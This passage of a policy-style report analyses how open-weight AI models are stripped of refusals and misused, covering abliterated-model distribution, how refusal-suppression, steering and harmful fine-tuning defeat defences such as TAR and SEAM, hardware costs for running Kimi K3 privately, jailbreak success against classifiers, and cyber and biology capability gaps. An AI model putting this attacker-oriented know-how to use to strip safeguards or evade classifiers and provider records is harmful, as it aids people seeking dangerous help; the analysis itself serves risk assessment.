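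Neither total is a number of people. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that bots, automated software and repeated downloads inflate such figures, especially for small models. The figures can also undercount users, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, and Hugging Face's figures leave out copies from other websites.

Most people who download these models may not intend to commit serious crimes. 10a Labs examined 1,643 publicly shared applications built on them and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots.

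Removing copies from websites has had little effect so far. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other modified models stayed up. 10a Labs found that more than 1,000 accounts had produced original modified models, and that 61% of those accounts had published only one. By contrast, three accounts were responsible for 52% of the compressed versions. Hugging Face could therefore achieve more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing hundreds of producers. One of the three accounts has already disappeared from the site, along with its 936 compressed versions, but 10a Labs says that copies remain elsewhere.

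Some users no longer need to download a modified model to use one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified open-weight models, including a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The company presents the service as a tool for security testing and, at the time of the article, had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Like any hosted service, it can keep records of what its customers ask.

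### Defences that try to survive tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One defence, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model's refusals survive real ones. Another, SEAM, is designed so that training the model for harm also degrades its general abilities.

Such defences tend to look stronger in the papers that propose them than in independent tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights.

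Attackers can also succeed without training the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested defended models against two simple attacks: suppressing the refusal signal and steering the start of the answer. The attacks raised the success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Kuo and colleagues' paper appears to be a fuller version of the same work and reports a top success rate of 96%. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after they suppressed the refusal signal.

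| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but it is hard to tell by how much, because elsewhere in the paper Kuo and colleagues give higher figures (68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench) for what seems to be the same attack on TAR. They also propose their own defence, which lowers the success rates of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

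TAR may also reduce a model's abilities so much that few developers would release it. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defence. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another ICML paper from 2026, reached a similar conclusion with three other models, including one with safety built into its original training and one with a self-destructing defence. Harmful answers increased substantially without any further training. The paper recommends that developers test a model against steering, signal suppression and further training before they release it. Developers rarely do even part of this. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published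 pre-release tests using harmful training.

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, trying nine kinds of attack, most of them based on further training, on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. On every model, at least one attack worked well without lowering the model's score on the general test by more than a tenth. In a separate experiment they added seven defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Against a much weaker attack, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such defences may therefore stop accidental damage or a weak attack.

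Filtering the training data holds up better than these defences. Some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of harmful training, but Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In October 2026 AISI published a test of filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of text. AISI found the filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

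### What the tests measure

In Kuo and colleagues' tests, another AI model read each request and answer and judged whether the exchange was harmful. An answer therefore counted as a success if it looked harmful, whether or not it was correct.

Their headline figures are also based on many attempts at each request. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they made up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant answered it. A single variant chosen at random succeeded against SEAM only 4% or 5% of the time. When they first compared the variants on separate requests and kept the best one, it succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Keeping the best five raised the HarmBench figure to 90%. An attacker can compare variants this way on a private computer without anyone noticing, so a patient one could plausibly reach the high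 figures.

Hossain and colleagues also score answers on how specific and convincing they are. They limited how much general ability a model could lose, because careless tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without that limit, one model's general test score fell from 59% to 18%.

Both sets of tests mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model, but these results are weak evidence about models with trillions of parameters. The tests also cover only refusals, so they provide little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

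### Reliability compared with a jailbreak

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's work on jailbreaks, said in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some hosted models had become much harder to break, but that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights (Davies, 2025). The test results published since then give little reason to revise that judgement.

The biggest difference for an attacker is how long a success lasts. Suppose a provider has a 30% chance each month of discovering and blocking a particular jailbreak. The chance that it still works after six months is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A modified model on the attacker's own computer will still behave the same way in six months, because the developer can't patch it or cut off access by closing an account.

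A modified model can still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj (2025), who examined 8,608 modified models and found they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The rate varies by model, and one commercial service reports that a version it commissioned refuses only 2.2% of the time. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or download a different copy.

Downloading a copy also means trusting whoever made it. The producer may have carelessly damaged the model, and Casper and colleagues warn that models passed between many people are more likely to contain hidden harmful behaviour that one of them added. An unskilled user would have trouble detecting either problem.

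A modified copy also doesn't improve over time. Customers of a hosted service get each new model when the provider releases it, but someone with a local copy has to wait for a better open-weight model and then for somebody to remove its safeguards. Removal can be quick. The maker of the automated tool says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

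## The hardware and skill needed to run a large open-weight model

A modified copy of a model is useful only to someone who can run it. An ordinary computer can run a small model, but the largest open-weight models need hardware that costs about $100,000 or more to buy, or about $70 an hour to rent. The main requirements are enough memory to hold the model's weights and the ability to read them quickly.

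Most published tests used Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so it should need about the same hardware.

### Fitting the weights into memory

A computer stores each parameter as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The weights therefore take up:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually stored parameters with 16 bits each. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need 5,600 GB that way. Quantisation means storing parameters with fewer bits. This saves memory but rounds the numbers, and too much rounding makes the model worse. Moonshot avoided most of that loss by training K3 to work with 4-bit weights, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page. At 4 bits, the formula gives:

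2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB

The actual files total 1,561 GB. According to Runpod, which rents out GPUs (the chips that run AI models), Moonshot used 4 bits per weight for most of the model but kept some parts at 16, so the average is about 4.5.

K3 is therefore slightly too big for NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server that the company says has eight GPUs and 1,440 GB of memory. The weights alone exceed that by about 120 GB, and the server also needs memory for the conversation. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives a minimum of 16 B200 GPUs, or two such servers. K3 "can barely fit" on a single DGX B300, a newer server with more memory.

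Several other combinations of hardware can hold the full model:

| Hardware | Total memory | Price to buy | Price to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 GPUs | 2,304 GB | – | about $72 an hour |
| 16 H200 GPUs | 2,256 GB | about $740,000 | about $69 an hour |
| 32 H100 GPUs | 2,560 GB | – | $64 an hour |
| 80 RTX 5090 gaming cards | 2,560 GB | $200,000 to $250,000 | – |
| 16 DGX Spark desktop computers | 2,048 GB | about $100,000 | – |

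The B300 rental price comes from Runpod, and the H100 rental price comes from Hyperstack. Both H200 prices come from Featherless, which sells API access to open models and so benefits if owning hardware looks expensive. The other purchase prices are rougher. King of Computer Media's *How much does it cost to deploy your own Kimi K3?* (2026) estimates the price for gaming cards, and a user on the model's Hugging Face discussion page gave the price for DGX Sparks.

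Renting is much cheaper for a short project. Two days on eight B300s from Runpod would cost about $3,450. Renting 16 H200s continuously would cost about $50,000 a month, so the total rent would match the purchase price of the servers after about 15 months, leaving out electricity and maintenance.

Featherless lists further compressed versions of K3, from 861 GB down to 466 GB, and considers the 861 GB version the smallest that still behaves like K3. One server with eight H200s could hold that version, which would halve the cost. Featherless warns that even this version does measurably worse on long chains of reasoning, and that the smallest versions are so degraded that K3's published test scores no longer apply.

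### How fast the model can write

To write each token, the hardware has to read the parameters it uses from memory. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The reading speed, or memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Like most of the largest open models, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its 2.8 trillion parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. Each expert layer has 896 experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Including the parts used for every token, K3 has 104 billion active parameters, or about 3.7% of the total. This greatly reduces computation and the amount of data read from memory for each token, and K3 would be extremely slow without it. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

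At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. NVIDIA gives the DGX B200's bandwidth as 64 TB (64,000 GB) per second, so two of them could in theory reach:

128,000 GB per second ÷ 52 GB ≈ 2,460 tokens per second

The true ceiling is lower because every token uses nearly all of the parts of K3 that Moonshot kept at 16 bits, even though they are a small share of the whole model. The dimensions on the description page suggest that these parts make up about half of the active parameters, which would raise the data read per token to roughly 135 GB and lower the ceiling to about 950.

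Actual speeds are lower still, partly because the GPUs have to keep exchanging results. In vLLM's test, one user got 118 tokens per second on 16 GB300s, which are newer than the B200. The speed rose to 370 when a small "draft" model predicted several tokens ahead and K3 checked them together. A draft model can partly get around the ceiling because each reading of the weights can then produce several tokens.

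Cheaper hardware has much less bandwidth. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, a hobbyist who posts as ciprianveg describes running the full model at home on 16 DGX Sparks. Each can read about 273 GB per second, according to NVIDIA's specification. Each token requires reading 135 GB, so 16 of them can generate at most about 32 tokens per second. The hobbyist got about 15, falling to 8 or 9 once the conversation reached 64,000 tokens. After more work on the software, they reported 21 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and 11 at 120,000 tokens.

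The gaming cards reached a similar speed. On the day Moonshot released the weights, X user Ning announced that K3 was running on 80 RTX 5090s at 20 tokens per second, in a post quoted by King of Computer Media. The figure is Ning's own and comes from before any tuning, so the cards may be able to run faster. King of Computer Media estimates that their electricity would cost more than $10,000 a month, whereas another user in the Spark thread says the Spark cluster draws barely over 2,000 watts, about as much as a kettle.

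### Slow runs on cheaper machines

K3 can run on much less hardware if most of the model is kept in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory but slower to read. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who ran a heavily compressed version on a machine with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s. Featherless calculates a ceiling of about 11 tokens per second for the 4-bit version on a server with ordinary memory, assuming the server reads 52 GB per token. At 135 GB per token, the ceiling would be about 4 tokens per second.

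A computer can also leave the experts on its disk and read them as it needs them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that someone ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. K2.5 has a trillion parameters, and a 4-bit version takes up 591 GB (*Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum), about six times the laptop's memory. Another person got about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 GB. The method also works for K3 on a single DGX Spark. SparkLab provides a version for this purpose in *Kimi K3 NVFP4*, but cautions that it is too slow for interactive use.

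Four tokens per second is close to reading speed, but K3 always reasons at length before it answers. If it wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user would wait about 21 minutes for the answer to begin. Someone with a few questions might accept that wait.

Speed matters far more when a model works on its own for a long time, writing code, running it and reading the results. Suppose such a task takes 100 million tokens:

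| Setup | Tokens per second | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on 16 GB300s, with a draft model | 370 | about 3 days |
| K3 on 16 GB300s, without one | 118 | about 10 days |
| K3 on 80 RTX 5090s | 20 | about 58 days |
| K3 on 16 DGX Sparks, long conversation | 11 | about 105 days |
| Compressed K3, mostly in ordinary memory | 4 | about 289 days |
| K2.5 on a 128 GB laptop | 1.7 | about 681 days |

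These times are upper estimates because they treat every token as output. Models process input faster, since they can handle many input tokens together, and most of the tokens in long tasks are usually input. The home machine that generated 4 tokens per second processed input at 50 to 70 tokens per second. If 90 million of the 100 million tokens were input, it would need about 46 days instead of 289. The Spark cluster, which processed input at around 650 tokens per second, would need about 12 days instead of 105. Software can also save the results of processing earlier parts of a conversation to avoid repeating that work.

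Users in the Spark thread disagreed about how much speed matters. After a day of real use, ciprianveg concluded that the cluster was too slow for autonomous coding tasks, but began to find it usable after the software improvements. Another user thought speed was not the obstacle, since K3 can work unsupervised for many hours. For an attacker, the importance of speed depends on the deadline. A slow model may be enough for someone who can leave it working for weeks, but it would be a serious handicap for an intruder who has to act before the victim notices.

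### Four ways to run an open model

Few people need to build anything like this to use an open model. They can rent the hardware, pay a company that already runs the model, or choose a smaller model.

| Option | Price | Skill | Who else may hold records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware for K3 | about $100,000 to $740,000 | High | Hardware sellers |
| Rented GPUs for K3 | about $64 to $72 an hour | Moderate | The rental company |
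| K3 through a company's API | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output | Low | The company that runs the model |
| Smaller model on one gaming card | about $2,500 to $3,100 for the card | Low | Whoever sold the card |

Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) lists API prices for K3. At those prices, a task with 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $420, or less if the company discounts repeated input. Renting GPUs would probably cost more. If Runpod's eight B300s matched the 118 tokens per second that vLLM measured on 16 GPUs, generating the output alone would take about 24 hours and cost about $1,700.

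An API is cheaper because many customers share the hardware. Each time a GPU reads some of the weights, it can use them for several customers' tokens at once, so it produces far more tokens per second in total than any one customer receives. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* calculates a cost of $0.10 per million tokens for a busy server that gives each user 50 tokens per second. That figure counts input as well as output, so it isn't directly comparable to the $15 price for output. Someone who rents a whole server for one conversation pays for capacity that mostly goes unused. They can use more of it, and narrow the price gap, if they can split the work into many parts that run at the same time.

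#### What each option allows an attacker to change

Apart from the difference in price, owning or renting the hardware lets the user run any version of the model, including one with its refusals removed. Runpod offers both a shared API and rented servers, but allows further training only on the servers.

A customer of an ordinary API gets the version the company chose, with its refusal training and any filters the company adds. An attacker still needs a jailbreak to misuse it, though jailbreaking may be easy, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker can also look for a company, such as Abliteration.ai, that serves modified models.

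Banning a customer is less effective for an open model than for a closed one. Someone Anthropic bans from Claude has to regain access through Anthropic or one of the few cloud companies that resell its models, but any company with the hardware can serve K3. Moonshot itself, Alibaba, Runpod and Featherless already do, and a ban from one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

#### Which options bring back a third party

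Renting hardware and using an API both put a company between the attacker and the model again, but the two kinds of company know different things. An API company can screen and record every request, but some choose not to. Featherless advertises that it logs no prompts or answers, so it would have little to give the police about a conversation, though it presumably still has account and payment details.

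A rental company has billing and connection records but doesn't normally see the conversations. Runpod's comparison of the two services describes the data on a rented server as under the customer's control. But the rental company owns the machine, and an investigator who learns of it in time may be able to get the data stored there.

A rental company can't tell much from a customer renting eight B300s to run K3, because Runpod publishes a guide to doing this and presumably expects many customers to follow it. Rental companies could ask for identification before renting out their largest servers, as some providers of hosted models do before unlocking restricted features. This would affect relatively few customers, since most people who want to try K3 can use an API.

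People who own their hardware have no such company watching them or keeping records, but they have to spend much more upfront or use a weaker model. Using someone else's exposed server avoids that expense, though few of those servers are likely to be big enough to run K3.

### Models that fit on one card

An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, which can hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each if nothing else uses the memory, and somewhat fewer in practice. K3 has at least 44 times as many. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a current model, fits easily because its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Willison was running it on his laptop in November 2026.

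Such a model can be fast. King of Computer Media gives the card's bandwidth as about 1.8 TB per second, so the ceiling for a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token is:

1,800 GB per second ÷ 13.5 GB ≈ 133 tokens per second

Even at half that speed, one card would generate text several times faster than the Spark cluster, for about 3% of the price. An attacker with a few thousand dollars therefore has to choose between a weaker model that runs quickly and a stronger one that may take all night.

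Single-card models trail the frontier by more than the best open models do, because the best open models don't fit on a single card. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the best open models somewhat less than a year behind the best closed ones, which is a rough minimum for the lag of single-card models. The extra lag probably varies by task. A small model has less room to store facts, so it may do relatively well at writing a short program and badly at recalling the details of an obscure laboratory method.

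The help available from a model on a single graphics card keeps improving, even if the model's distance from the frontier never shrinks, because the card's owner can replace last year's model with a better one of the same size for free. Governments worried about a particular dangerous ability therefore have to ask when a single-card model will reach it, as well as how far such models trail today's best.

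### The skills involved and how far coding agents replace them

Using an API takes little more skill than using a chatbot, and free programs have made it similarly easy to run a small model at home. K3 is harder to run, and vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide for the model, rates the difficulty as "hard".

Someone who rents a server has to know how to manage it remotely, install the right software and move about 1.5 TB of files onto it. Runpod expects this to take about an hour if nothing goes wrong. Hyperstack's own staff, in a single run, had the model answering eleven minutes after they started the software on the company's 32 H100s. Beginners would probably take longer and pay for the server while they worked out what had gone wrong. For example, Runpod says the model takes about half an hour to start and can look as if it has crashed.

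Building a cluster at home demands much more. The Spark owner had to connect 16 computers through network switches, adapt the software to their chips and spend over an hour testing each change. Someone without experience might not have noticed that the first speed measurements were misleadingly high. The model had been stuck in loops, and repeated text is easy for a draft model to guess.

Much of this knowledge spreads once one person has worked it out. The Spark owner published the modified software for others to use, and vLLM and Runpod provide complete set-ups. The next person mainly has to follow instructions and adjust for differences on their own machine.

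Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can also do part of that work. They can read an error message, look up the documentation and try a fix, which is a large part of setting up a server. Moonshot reports that its K3 model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. Willison describes hobbyists who use automated research loops to find ways of running large models faster on small machines. But these hobbyists already understood the subject, so their results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

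Agents can probably replace more skill with a rented server than with a home cluster. An agent could plausibly handle most of the installation on a rented server for someone who can follow its explanations. With a home cluster, a person still has to choose and connect the equipment and recognise when a result is too good to be true. With either option, an agent can't supply the money or make an unskilled user better at judging whether a dangerous answer is correct.

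An attacker who asks a hosted coding agent for help installing K3 creates another record. The task is legitimate, so the provider has no reason to block the request or flag the account. But if the attacker later becomes a suspect, investigators could use any logs the provider still has to find out that the attacker set up a private model, and roughly when.

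## How capable the model is at the end of each route

An attacker who jailbreaks a hosted model starts with a stronger model, but the jailbreak may reduce its accuracy. Careful tampering reduces an open-weight model's accuracy only slightly, but that model was weaker to begin with. Which route helps the attacker more depends on whether the loss from the jailbreak is larger than the original capability gap between the two models, and both vary greatly with the task.

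### The jailbreak tax

More capable models lose far less accuracy than weaker ones when jailbroken, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). In 2025 this loss, known as the jailbreak tax, looked large enough to work as a safeguard. Nikolić and colleagues had tried eight kinds of attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the most damaging reduced the model's accuracy by more than 90%, although others barely reduced it.

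The team, from Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the question in some kind of code. The questions themselves were harmless multiple-choice ones about biology and other sciences, which stood in for dangerous requests. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. They measured the loss against the same model's normal score:

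Jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy)

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its maximum effort setting. This is partly because weaker models often fail to decode the disguised question and so never get to answer it.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: normal score | Opus 4.6: score under a jailbreak | Opus 4.6: tax |
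|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hazardous biology | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| Planning of DNA cloning | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

Nearly two-thirds of Opus's loss comes from the cloning test, and without that test its average loss would be about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and a typical jailbreak adds almost 16,000 tokens to each. Across all the models, performance fell more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions that mainly test recall.

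The average accuracy loss over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to what a serious attacker would lose, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests. Some complicated codes got past the classifiers between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest automated method, which only attackers with enough resources can run, got past them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, or about 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

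These results cover only Anthropic's models, and the company has since released stronger ones. They also come from multiple-choice questions, while a real attacker wants a plan or a piece of code. But Anthropic has little to gain from showing that its own models stay capable under a jailbreak, which makes the finding easier to believe.

### Jailbreaks in long tasks

A jailbreak may reduce a model's capability much more when the model works on its own for many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a research agent 30 open-ended biology tasks, for which it searched the web and passed work to other agents. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals to measure how the jailbreaks affected the work itself. The agent normally scored 58.6%. Across nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%. On the multiple-choice tests, the same model's scores had fallen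 by only 8% to 15%.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so an attacker who picked the right jailbreak, or adapted one to the task, might lose little. But with jailbreaks that relied on a code, the agent used the code in only about a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, and a provider's monitor would probably have flagged the others. Using the code in every turn might reduce accuracy further.

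Long tasks also give classifiers more chances to interrupt. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifier in 98% of exchanges and a task takes 50 exchanges. If the exchanges were independent, the chance of finishing without a block would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real exchanges are not independent, and an attacker can retry, so the actual chance would differ. The jailbreak tax does not include this kind of loss.

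### What tampering does to an open model

OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test of an open-weight model before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

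The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. This cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its GPQA score. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They trained the biology version with a web browser and specialist material, and the hacking version on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

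Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model from April 2025. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to simulate a perfect jailbreak. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average. Gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

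Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused the tasks, and the extra training made no clear difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. An attacker who paid for the whole programme would therefore have gained little over one who only removed the refusals.

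OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have achieved more. The result is more than a year old, and OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields, so a model less capable than o3 was below that level too. It would be much less reassuring if a model fell short of today's best hosted models by a similar margin.

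Few tests since then have measured what a leading open model can do after tampering. Government evaluators usually test the model as its developer released it, so their scores are closer to a minimum for what a tampered version can do. Tampering need not lower those scores much, since Hossain and colleagues could remove the safeguards from every model they tested while reducing its general test score by a tenth or less.

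### How far open models trail at hacking

Evaluators express a capability gap in months by finding the closed model that scores about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

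AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models did worse on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

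The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One run of 100 million tokens on a network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

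An attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if V4-Pro fails only some of the time, but not if every run stops at a step the model can't do.

### Kimi K3

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the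 41 flaws.

In the second test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

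K3 attempted all of this work despite its safeguards, so an attacker may not need to tamper with it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 similarly refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, though it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. Removing refusals therefore helps an attacker less with hacking than with subjects where the request itself sounds dangerous.

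The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. The first publicly evaluated models to solve one were closed models, in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in a harder set that requires original research into flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the closed models' remaining advantage comes less from knowing more about security than from completing long operations more reliably.

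K3 does better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests this could be because Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged. If so, K3 would have seen few answers about hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. The accusation is unproven, but a hosted model's classifiers could plausibly also limit the hacking ability of models trained on its answers. Part of the gap in K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot's own decision to leave cybersecurity data out of the training.

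### Why the estimates of the lag differ

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated the lag at three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's separate index for hacking.

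These figures suggest that open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than in general. CAISI's results suggest the opposite, as GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with the newer Opus 4.6 at hacking.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
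| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5, so a general index with many such tests will show a small gap. On CAISI's private software test, which developers could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The set-up matters too. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a few points below its score in the joint evaluation two weeks later.

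The gap between open and closed models depends on when it is measured, because both improve in jumps. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already 6 points ahead. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to nearly 8 points, but the lag was still five months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag may be noise.

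The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. K3 completed it once about three months later, but was still much less reliable. AISI warns that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag does not predict when open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

### Evidence about biology

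Much less is known about the gap in biology. AISI tested only hacking and cautions against applying its result to other subjects. The gpt-oss test gives a rough estimate for 2025, when the altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests a little less than four months after o3 came out. But by then OpenAI had a more capable hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as high-risk in biology.

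When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions in 2026, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did with their safeguards on. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the jailbreak tax can apply to open models too. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded copy can avoid that loss.

CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong protocol could waste months of an attacker's time. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 answers more readily than competing American models, but not whether its answers are as good.

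General science scores suggest the capability gap is small for factual questions. It may be larger for practical laboratory problems, where gpt-oss fell short of human experts even after targeted training.

### Comparing the jailbreak tax with the gap

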